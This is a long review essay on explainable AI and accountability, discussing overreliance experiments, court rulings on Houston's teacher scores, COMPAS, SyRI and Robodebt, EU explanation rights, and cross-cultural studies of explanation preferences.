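People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when an AI is wrong and should be overruled. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the AI was 73 percent accurate at each of two tasks. People alone were 55 percent accurate at telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, and people and the AI together were 69 percent accurate, worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds in pictures, people alone scored 81 percent, and with the AI they scored 90 percent.

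This seems to conflict with Bogani and colleagues, who conclude that explanations help most when people are unsure of the answer. Both findings can be true if explanations help people who can check them without already knowing the answer. Someone who cannot name a sparrow can still see whether its chest is striped, and an applicant who knows nothing about credit scoring can check whether their income and address are correct.

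Having something to check the explanation against also helps people find errors. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. Feedback on outcomes can also provide a check over many cases, but loan officers get it only for the loans they approve.

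*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system. The apartment experiments suggest that the first can make the second more effective, since people corrected more mistakes when they had made their own estimates before seeing the formula. An employer could ask loan officers to make their own estimates first, but officers who have two minutes for each application will probably skip this step, in the same way that many participants ignored the features they could change. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites other research which found that explanations that are quick to read reduce overreliance.

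Participants in most of these experiments also had the final say, which real decision-makers may not. A loan officer has good reason to accept the score, whatever the explanation reveals, if overruling it requires a manager's permission or if the officer is blamed only for loans that go wrong after an overruling. Better explanations cannot make up for an officer's lack of authority to overrule the score, or for an applicant's lack of an appeal to someone who can change the decision.

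### What the public would give up

The public values explanations, but apparently not above accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People favoured interpretable AI across many uses, and thought interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. When they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, especially under those same conditions.

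This supports London's view that a blanket preference for simpler models would be a mistake, at least if public opinion should count. But the choice assumes that a lender or hospital has to give up one to get the other, which Rudin disputes for data such as income and debt. The choice also concerns the accuracy of the system rather than of the decisions staff make with it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made worse decisions with the more accurate AI, so a person who wants correct decisions should ask how well the staff perform with each system. People who compare systems in a survey also don't know whether a system will get their own case wrong, and someone whom a lender has already refused by mistake might choose differently.

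## What courts and regulators have demanded

Courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on cases even when organisations kept their systems secret. If accountability required an explanation of the system, an organisation could escape judgement by withholding one.

### Scores that teachers could not check

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores grew compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with a statistical model called EVAAS. Its software divided each teacher's result by the standard error, a measure of the result's uncertainty, and sorted the resulting scores into five bands. A teacher who scored −2.01 was rated "well below" the expected growth and one who scored −1.99 only "below", although an expert saw no meaningful difference between the two scores.

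Teachers could lose their jobs over a low rating. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but in each of three school years it removed only 20 to 25 percent of them. The union and nine teachers sued in 2014. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote that the teachers had received a general description of the scoring method, a guide to reading their results, and a list of the pupils linked to them, but not the equations, the computer code or the other pupils' scores. The district had never audited the teachers' scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access than any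 teacher would get. The district said that correcting a mistake would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other teachers' scores.

Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court found the dismissals unfair even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. Smith held that the teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores for themselves.

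This ruling allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial, but the district settled in October 2017. Ravitch (2017) reproduces the union's announcement, which says the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel to discuss how it evaluates teachers.

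Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly, by its own method and from the right data. This standard did not quite require an explanation. If the district had used a neural network and handed over its weights and all the data, the teachers' expert could have rerun it and confirmed every score, even though nobody could have said why the network rated one teacher below another. Smith also rejected the argument that EVAAS was too poor a measure of teaching to be constitutional, because governments may use "blunt tools". A teacher with a correctly calculated score from a bad measure would therefore have lost on both points.

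The district had to answer for its policy even though SAS never revealed its method. Smith wrote that the right remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district argued that the score was only one factor in a dismissal, but its own targets, contract rules and letters to teachers suggested otherwise. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep records of this kind.

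### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from the risk-scoring program COMPAS, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the COMPAS ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

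Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret. He had seen the score and the answers to 21 questions behind it, including his number of arrests (12). He could correct a wrong answer, but he could not find out how much each answer counted. Similarly, a loan applicant might see that the lender had recorded a debt of 5 but not that the formula doubled it.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that he had a fair chance to check the answers and dispute the result, but it limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

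Reports that include COMPAS scores must now carry written warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that the program was not developed for sentencing. The warnings also state that some studies raise the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such warnings may not help much. In the apartment experiments, the note that helped people correct the model pointed to the specific apartments that were unusual. The COMPAS warnings are the same for every defendant, so a judge learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low for that defendant.

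The Houston ruling mentioned Loomis as a case in which the score had not determined the outcome. This suggests a sensible rule, that people are entitled to more disclosure when an output carries more weight, but the rule is hard to apply because only the judge knows how much the score mattered. The sentencing judge in Loomis later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. That statement is weak evidence, given how confidently people in Johansson's experiments explained choices they had not made. The judge had also named the risk scores among the reasons for refusing probation, which is very close to the use the higher court prohibited.

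The sentencing judge had to give reasons that another court could review, so there was some accountability even without an explanation of the score. The company that made COMPAS was not accountable to anyone. It asked to submit a brief about how the program worked, but the court refused. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, thought the court should have accepted the brief. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and she wrote that their lack of understanding was "a significant problem". An explanation would at least have helped them decide whether warnings were enough.

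### A fraud detector the state would not describe

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from different public bodies, covering up to 17 categories of data such as work, housing and taxes. The software gave points for suspicious signs, which might include a very rapid rise in the bank balance of someone on benefits. A person whose total reached a threshold could be flagged in a risk report, which might lead to an investigation. The government used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas.

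Several civil society groups and a trade union sued the state over SyRI. They did not have to find anyone whom the system had wrongly flagged, because they were challenging the legislation behind it. The state refused to disclose the risk model, even to the judges, because it said people could then adjust their behaviour. It told the judges that SyRI used a simple decision tree, and they replied that they could not verify this. The law did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report on them existed, although people could ask to consult a register.

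In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life and had no binding effect. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to collect and compare data. But the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", so the judges could not tell whether the model treated people as suspicious because they were poor or came from immigrant families. They also objected that no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data.

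As in Houston, the state lost partly because it had withheld the information. Although the court strongly favoured transparency, it did not treat public disclosure as strictly necessary. It objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards to compensate. An independent inspector with full access might therefore have been acceptable, even if the public never saw the model.

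If the state described SyRI accurately, the system was simple enough for anyone to follow, and Rudin's advice to use interpretable models would not have helped, because the problem was secrecy. Secrecy, in the form of trade secrets, was also the obstacle in Houston and in Loomis's case. None of these rulings establishes what a court would do about a system that its own makers could not explain, and ordering them to disclose the system would not solve that problem.

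### A simple rule that was still unlawful

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that spread annual income evenly over the year, shows how little a comprehensible rule can achieve by itself. For the seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, averaging gives:

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | 2,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
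| Income after averaging | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. This person claimed it only while out of work and correctly received 500 dollars each time. On an income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight, the entitlement would have been 500 − 0.5 × 900 = 50 dollars. The software would calculate an overpayment of 450 dollars for each of 13 fortnights, and the person would receive a demand for 5,850 dollars they did not owe.

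Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year but not for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The law based entitlement on earnings in each fortnight, so an annual average could not prove a debt. Yet the government expected people to disprove the debt, often by finding payslips from years earlier.

Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. Early letters often did not mention averaging, so many people did not get a proper explanation at first. But by early 2017, journalists and the national ombudsman had described the method publicly, and tribunal members had started to reject debts based on it. Those decisions settled only the individual cases, and the government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method. The government kept raising debts in the same way until November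 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. By then it had wrongly claimed more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars from over 400,000 people.

This is strong evidence that explanation is not sufficient for accountability. For more than two years, anyone could have learned how the scheme worked and why it was wrong, yet the debts continued. Publicity helped, because lawyers had to know about the averaging to argue that it was unlawful. But it took a court that could bind the government to stop the practice, and the court did not establish who was responsible. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, reported on responsibility in 2023. It used emails, legal advice and testimony to establish what ministers and officials had known, which no one could have learned from the formula.

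### What the rulings turned on

| | What the forum knew about the calculation | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | The general method | The district's policies, and its admission that teachers could not verify their scores |
| Loomis | The questions, the answers and the final scores | The judge's other reasons for the sentence |
| SyRI | A few examples of suspicious signs | Missing safeguards in the legislation |
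| Robodebt | The whole rule | A court case about the rule, then an inquiry into the officials |

Disclosure of the rule decided only the Robodebt case. The courts in Houston and The Hague looked mainly at how public bodies had arranged to use a system, and found those arrangements sufficient grounds to rule against the bodies. No case depended on an explanation of why the system produced a particular person's result.

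Such explanations may still be important, for two reasons. First, well-known cases are a biased sample because they leave out people who never learned enough to complain. Second, the rulings did little to explain individual results to the people affected. Houston's teachers won protection from dismissal without finding out whether their own scores were right, and someone flagged by SyRI would not have learned why from the judgment.

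### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which does not create rights by itself, so it could be disputed whether people had a right to one.

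SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, reports that in the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court ruled that a score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Before the ruling, an agency could say that it only supplied a number and the lender decided, while the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had arrived at the number. The court did not say what the agency then has to tell people.

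The same court answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, it said only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good.

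The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, which must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

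For the refused loan applicant, the most important requirement is that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A lender could no longer mention the debt and leave out the years at the address. The words "actually applied" also seem to require faithfulness. A lender with a neural network could list the inputs and give a true counterfactual, but would find it much harder to describe the principles that its network applied. The court did not have to say what happens then, because the firm in this dispute could explain its score but refused to.

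In Houston, Smith wanted people to be able to repeat the calculation, whether or not they understood it, whereas European judges wanted people to understand how a result was calculated. The Court of Justice would not accept a complex formula alone, even though an expert would need one to repeat the calculation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving the woman both the formula and a list of other people's scores, so that she could check what the firm told her.

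The Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. This is better for the individual than what happened in Loomis's case, where not even the judges saw the method. It also lets an independent body compare the company's explanation with the real calculation, which would have been useful to a woman whose information contradicted her refusal.

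The court's reasoning supports the view that decision subjects need explanations. It held that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot fully use their right to contest it. This describes the purpose of the right to an explanation, but it is not evidence that explanations get mistakes corrected. An Austrian court had ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019. Her experience since then is discouraging, because the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that she had already been told enough, and she was still in court more than five years after the ruling.

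### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender may avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover many of these cases. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses, explains that the article applies to decisions based on a high-risk system's output even if a person was involved. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, and the builder must supply the information needed for it. High-risk uses include credit assessment, hiring and education. The right does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.

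Article 86 requires the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Much of that explanation concerns the organisation's own conduct. A lender might have to say whether its loan officer could overrule the score, and an applicant would learn more from that about whom to complain to than from a list of influential inputs.

It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation takes effect. The original date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general starting date did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main rules on high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it already applies. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*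 reports that the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and essential services is 2 December 2027. If these systems do not legally count as high-risk until then, the right cannot apply to them before that date.

An applicant refused a loan today would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR. The GDPR may change too. The European Commission has proposed amendments, which lawmakers were still negotiating when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

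### Checking explanations against the law

A clear and accurate explanation can still describe an unlawful decision. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) propose automatically checking whether the reasons a public agency gives could legally justify its decision. They first published the proposal in December 2025 and tested it on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme.

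A language model translates the programme's regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source. It then translates the agency's letter into the same form. A program called a solver checks whether the facts, the letter and the rules can all be true together. If they cannot, it lists the rules involved in the conflict.

In one real case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month from his job and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41, which was above the $2,082 limit the researchers used. The solver found the letter consistent with the rules. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver found a contradiction and pointed to the regulation on income limits.

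They repeated this with 50 appeal cases, checking each in its original form and with the decision reversed. The system correctly judged 90 percent of the cases about student status and all of those about income, residency, citizenship and resources. It was worse at identifying the relevant rule, especially for income. Reversing the decision creates a very obvious error, whereas an error in a real letter is more likely to be a misapplied exception or a missing relevant fact. The researchers acknowledge that their test does not cover the full complexity of real decisions.

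Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's system examines only the reasons in an agency's letter, so it works the same way whether a neural network, a fixed set of rules or a caseworker made the decision. An agency could use it to catch unjustifiable letters before sending them, without learning anything about how a model works internally. The system therefore casts doubt on their claim that interpretability is necessary for accountability.

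Robodebt would be a hard test for such a system. Suppose a letter had said, "You earned 1,000 dollars in this fortnight, so you were entitled to only 50 dollars." That reasoning is valid under the invented benefit rule above, so a solver that took the income figure as a fact would approve the letter. The solver could detect the problem only if the letter identified the figure as an average and the encoded rules required actual earnings. Otherwise, someone would still have to compare the figure with the person's payslips.

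## Whether the need for explanation differs across cultures

The rulings described so far come from the United States, Europe and Australia, and most experiments on explanations have also tested people in rich Western countries. People elsewhere might want a different kind of explanation, or might have less need for any. A bank could rewrite the letters explaining its decisions to suit different preferences, but it could justify sending no letters only if its customers had less need for explanations.

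### Character and circumstance

Suppose a nurse goes to help a patient in trouble. One observer says she cares about people, which is an internalist explanation because it cites something in her mind. Another says looking after patients is her job, which is an externalist explanation because it cites her role. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) summarises psychological studies which found that the kind of explanation people prefer varies with culture. Participants in the US mostly explained behaviour by people's attitudes, character or beliefs. Participants in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited social norms, economic circumstances or the difficulty of a task. In some Pacific societies, people expect one another not to speculate about what others are thinking, at least in public.

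Peters and Carman think this matters for AI because most explanations of AI outputs resemble the internalist kind. Post-hoc explanations usually cite factors inside the model, and researchers often word them as if the software had a mind. One learning app told pupils that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. An externalist explanation would be that the exercise had suited most other pupils at that level. AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), a plain-language article on the same research, gives the example of a medical program that explains a flu diagnosis by citing the patient's symptoms and the diagnostic criteria in its training.

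The psychological research supports only a cautious prediction about AI. Several of the studies date from the 1980s and 1990s, and they were about how people explain other people's behaviour. Someone who attributes a bank robbery to the robber's poverty may still want to know exactly how a loan model used her income. Peters and Carman also cite a study of virtual agents in which participants from non-Western countries emphasised that the agent was artificial, while Western participants emphasised how human it seemed. People who regard software as a thing may not explain its behaviour the way they explain a person's.

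The distinction between internalist and externalist explanations is also less clear for software than for people. Peters and Carman classify a feature attribution as internalist because it shows how the model weighed its inputs. But if the attribution includes an applicant's debt, it identifies a circumstance of the applicant's life, the kind of cause used in externalist explanations of human behaviour.

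Externalist explanations can also sound natural but be false. The flu explanation cites the criteria that the program was supposed to learn, so it would be false if the program had instead learned to rely on the patient's age. But an externalist explanation of a refused loan could describe the lender's policy, the reasons for it and the duties of the staff who applied it. If people in some cultures do prefer externalist explanations, they may be asking more about the organisation than about its model.

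Psychologists often call a culture individualist if its people see themselves as separate from others, and collectivist if they see themselves as closely connected to others. Peters and Carman warn that people within any country differ a great deal, so designers who rely on these labels may stereotype their users.

### What 206 studies left out

To find out whether researchers had taken such differences into account, Peters and Carman searched three databases in July 2022 for studies that had asked people about explanations of AI decisions. They found 206, published from 2012 onwards, and 183 of these focused on internalist explanations. Seven considered explanations that cite social rules, context or social functions. None compared how people respond to the two kinds.

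In 193 of the studies (93.7 percent), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect how people respond. Nearly half did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3 percent) had only Western participants, 11 had both Western and non-Western participants, and 9 had only non-Western participants. The US appeared in 53 studies, China in five and India in four. One study included people from Africa but did not name a country.

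Researchers still tended to write as if their results applied to everyone. Peters and Carman found broad conclusions, such as "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should", in 75 of the 107 studies, and 63 of those studies had tested only Western participants. Of 34 literature reviews, 28 did not mention that cultures might differ in the explanations they need, and only one warned against generalising too far.

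These figures show a gap in the evidence, but they do not show that needs differ. If every study had tested only Germans, nobody would know whether Kenyans respond in the same way. Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody had the data to tell whether people from collectivist and individualist cultures respond differently to the two kinds of explanation, and that a broad conclusion from a Western sample can turn out to be right. Their search covered only papers in English, so it would have missed research published in Chinese.

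The gap is widest for poorer countries. Peters and Carman cite a 2022 review by the computer scientist Chinasa Okolo and colleagues, who looked for work on explainable AI in the Global South, a common term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They found only three papers that had engaged with or involved people there. Okolo has since argued for an intercultural ethics for explainable AI. WUN's *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (2026) describes a planned experiment with partners in New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia and the Netherlands, which may provide more evidence.

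### Styles of thinking

Some researchers have tried to trace such differences to how people think. Psychologists call thinking analytic when people focus on prominent objects and their properties, and holistic when they take in the whole scene and the relationships within it. Earlier studies found more analytic thinking among Western participants and more holistic thinking among East Asian ones, so a link between thinking style and preferred explanations would suggest that these preferences differ between cultures.

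Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors*, found a link between cognitive style and the explanations people prefer. Participants considered AI agents in four scenarios, including one about diabetes and one about shopping. An agent could explain an action by its goal (what it was trying to achieve) or by its belief (what it took to be true). Holistic thinkers tended to prefer explanations based on goals, while analytic thinkers tended to prefer those based on beliefs. Preferences also varied with gender, religious beliefs, education and political party, all of which can differ among people in the same country.

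For *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, the same researchers then asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. Some explanations gave the robot's belief, such as "It was close to a usual mealtime" for preparing a meal. Others gave its goal, gave both, or only restated the action. Each participant rated seven explanations of each type from 1 to 7, so the total for a type could range from 7 to 49. The median was 42 for the combined explanations, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements. The combined type came first or tied for first for 64 percent of participants.

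Thinking style had smaller effects, which went in different directions. Because some people rate everything highly, the researchers subtracted each person's score for restatements from their other scores. After this adjustment, people who traced events to the interaction between an actor and its surroundings found the combined explanations more useful, while people who attended to the whole scene more than to its details found them less useful. Psychologists count both tendencies as holistic, so a designer who knew only that people in some country think holistically could not tell whether to give them more or less information.

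Kopecka and colleagues warn against applying these results outside the UK. Their studies also don't test the contrast that interests Peters and Carman, since goals and beliefs are both inner states. The mealtime example again shows how hard that contrast is to draw, because it counts as a belief of the robot but mentions only the time of day.

### Germany and South Korea

*The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception of the AI Chatbot "ExplainitAI"*, by Said, Kang and Potinteu, directly compares Germany and South Korea. The researchers used quotas to recruit 297 people across the two countries and had them evaluate a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They varied the topic and one aspect of explanation, the contextual information the chatbot gave.

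The Korean participants trusted the chatbot more, enjoyed using it more and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. People trusted it less on disputed topics such as migration than on health or entertainment. The effect of the contextual information depended on the country and the topic, which gives some reason to expect that an explanation tested in one country will have a different effect in another.

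However, the study measured how people perceive a chatbot, and someone can trust a system and still need an explanation from it. A Korean applicant who trusts banks has as much to lose from a mistyped debt as a German applicant who doesn't, and may be less likely to look for the mistake. The chatbot also only provided information, and people may want much more explanation when a decision goes against them, such as a loan refusal.

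### Choosing between principles

The most relevant comparison of countries, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), measured what people want from AI systems in general. It had 829 participants: 246 in the US, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each person imagined a medical treatment, a loan application or a course of study, then chose 11 times between two AI systems. Each system came with four of 11 ethical principles, summarised in short phrases. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight people gave each principle compared with solidarity, whose weight was set at zero.

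Privacy had the greatest weight overall, at 0.226, followed by justice and fairness, and then transparency. Four of the principles relate to explanation and accountability.

| Principle | What participants read | Weight overall | Difference in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and fairness | Fair design, prevention of bias, a chance to appeal | 0.176 | −0.083 |
| Transparency | Open about how it works, decisions explained simply, public source code and use of data | 0.155 | −0.061 (not significant) |
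| Responsibility | Developers accept legal liability, support for whistleblowers | 0.124 | −0.073 |
| Freedom and autonomy | Free expression, active consent, protection from manipulation | 0.049 | −0.075 |

These preferences are modest. According to the model, if two systems differed only in that one offered transparency and the other solidarity, about 54 percent of people would choose the transparent one. For freedom and autonomy, the figure would be about 51 percent.

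Transparency and autonomy both had less weight in China than elsewhere, by almost the same amount, but only the difference for autonomy was statistically significant. This doesn't show that people in China care as much about transparency as everyone else, because the study may have been too small to establish a difference. Most principles had less weight in China, which could mean that participants there cared less about them or chose less consistently.

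The ranking of the principles within China is more informative. Justice and fairness came first, transparency second, and freedom and autonomy last. If people wanted explanations only because they valued individual autonomy, a group that ranked autonomy last should not have ranked transparency so high. This counts against the argument that explicability has little to offer people who do not share the Western ideal of the self-directed individual.

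This is only one result, though, and the descriptions make it harder to interpret. Some participants may have chosen transparency for the public source code rather than the explanations. The phrase about free expression may have affected choices in China for reasons unrelated to loans or medical treatment. The participants came from online panels, and those in China were on average almost ten years younger than those in the US. Three of the four countries are Western, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

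Carroll and colleagues also grouped participants by their choices and found large differences within countries. The biggest group, 47 percent of the sample, gave significant weight only to responsibility. Its members seemed fairly indifferent to explanations as long as someone would be liable for mistakes. Chinese participants were more likely than others to be in this group, but much of it came from other countries. People also gave transparency 0.057 less weight than usual when choosing an educational system, which is about as large as the difference for China.

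### Cows, currencies and ultrasound

Fieldwork gives a better idea of what people do when they depend on a system they cannot question. *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) draws on 20 months of research in sub-Saharan Africa and interviews with 255 people, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa.

In Kenya, farmers sent photographs of their cows to a service that detected diseases and suggested treatments. Some called the software "magical" and wanted to know how it worked, but even the local technicians who helped them could not explain it. Herders of Boran and Sahiwal cattle complained that it often labelled healthy animals as undernourished. These breeds are small and lean, which suits long walks to pasture. The platform's ideal weights resembled those of larger Western breeds such as the Holstein. The herders suspected that the software did not suit their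 animals but had no way to confirm it. Some found it hard to justify buying the recommended supplements, even where the advice may have been sound.

These herders lacked much the same information as the refused loan applicant whose letter omits the baseline. The phrase "underweight compared with a Holstein" would have shown them what was wrong. A European farmer with an unusual breed would need the same information, so the case gives no sign that Kenyans need explanations less. The herders' situation differed because the developers had tested their product on other people's cows and were too far away to ask.

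Currency dealers in Nigeria's capital used an app that forecast black-market exchange rates. Some wanted to know the developers' names so that they could rely on the developers' prestige when customers asked where a forecast came from. This resembles an externalist explanation, because it cites who built the app instead of how the model produced the forecast. Prestige is weak evidence that a forecast is right, but a name also gives people someone to complain to, which serves the accountability half of explicability. A Nigerian user might have told the developers about the app's other faults. For example, it covered more than 40 currencies but listed Nigeria's as "other".

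In Tanzania, a women's health organisation used AI to interpret ultrasound scans for women who could not afford or easily reach a specialist. Some of the women became worried or stopped trusting the software when it flagged a possible problem without an explanation, or when its assessment changed from one scan to the next. The staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the foreign developers for training. Some of them then began explaining the results in Swahili, including what a measurement meant, where the software might be wrong and when to have a further check. Effoduh compares these staff with griots, the West African storytellers who preserve a community's history and interpret it for others.

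Effoduh reports that the midwives improved the women's understanding and trust, but gives no figures on whether anyone caught more of the software's errors. Still, a midwife has a clear advantage over a printed explanation because she can answer follow-up questions and knows enough about pregnancy to doubt a result. Vredenburgh wanted decision subjects in rich countries to have free access to experts for similar reasons, so the need for a human interpreter is not unique to Africa.

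Effoduh's example from lending is the *chama*, an informal savings group common in Kenya, whose members pay in regularly and lend from the pooled money. None of the credit-scoring tools Effoduh came across in the region could explain the creditworthiness people show by taking part in one. Suppose a woman has paid into her *chama* every month for six years, and a lender refuses her a loan because she has no formal credit history. Like the applicant whose building burned down, she needs the lender to consider something its formula leaves out, and even a clear explanation of the refusal would not meet that need.

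The interviews cannot show how African needs compare with needs elsewhere, because Effoduh did not interview a comparison group. The article also does not report how many of the 255 people wanted explanations. But it gives several examples of people asking for them without prompting from European guidelines, which would be surprising if the need were foreign to them.

### Rights on paper

Several non-Western countries have given people legal rights to information about automated decisions.

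| Country | Law | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| China | Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | An explanation of an automated decision with a major effect on them |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act, as amended with effect from 2024 | An explanation of a fully automated decision |
| Brazil | General Data Protection Law (2018) | A review, and clear information about the criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets |
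| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act (2013) | Enough information about the underlying logic to respond to the decision |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act (2019) and regulations of 2021 | Meaningful information about the logic, and a fresh look at the decision |

These laws do not prove that people everywhere need explanations, because legislators copied some of the rules from other jurisdictions. Kenya's Act sets out almost the same procedure as the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act of 2018. Under both, the organisation must notify the person in writing that it has made a solely automated decision, and the person can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. The South African provision borrows much of its structure from a European directive of 1995. Countries also have a commercial reason to follow Europe, because companies can transfer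 personal data out of the EU more easily if the EU considers the destination's protection adequate. The EU recognised South Korea's protection as adequate in 2021.

Rules that legislators did not copy from European data protection law are better evidence of local demand. The article of the Chinese law that provides for explanations also forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. The ban responded to public anger at platforms that seemed to charge loyal customers more. South Africa's National Credit Act of 2005 already entitled people who were refused credit to learn the "dominant reason", whether a clerk or a computer decided.

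South Africa's 1996 constitution goes further and gives people a right to written reasons when official action harms their rights. This was a response to apartheid, under which officials had used wide powers with little duty to justify themselves. Kenya adopted a similar right in its 2010 constitution. Both countries inherited much of their public law from Britain, but neither can have simply copied this right, because English law still has no general duty to give reasons. People who had lived under unaccountable officials had their own grounds for demanding it.

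The laws also differ in how far opacity excuses a failure to explain. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides that affected people should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. A lender that uses a neural network could argue that such an explanation is not possible. The EU's highest court stated no such exception in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

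The widest agreement is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. It states that people should know when AI has informed a decision about them, have access to the reasons if the decision affects their rights, and be able to take the matter to a member of staff who can correct it. The Recommendation is not binding, so governments gave up little by agreeing to it, but those that adopted it will find it harder to dismiss these principles later as a foreign imposition.

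Effoduh reports that in 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights decided to study AI, taking into account African norms and values, including ubuntu. According to Effoduh, the aim is AI systems that whole communities can understand, as well as individuals.

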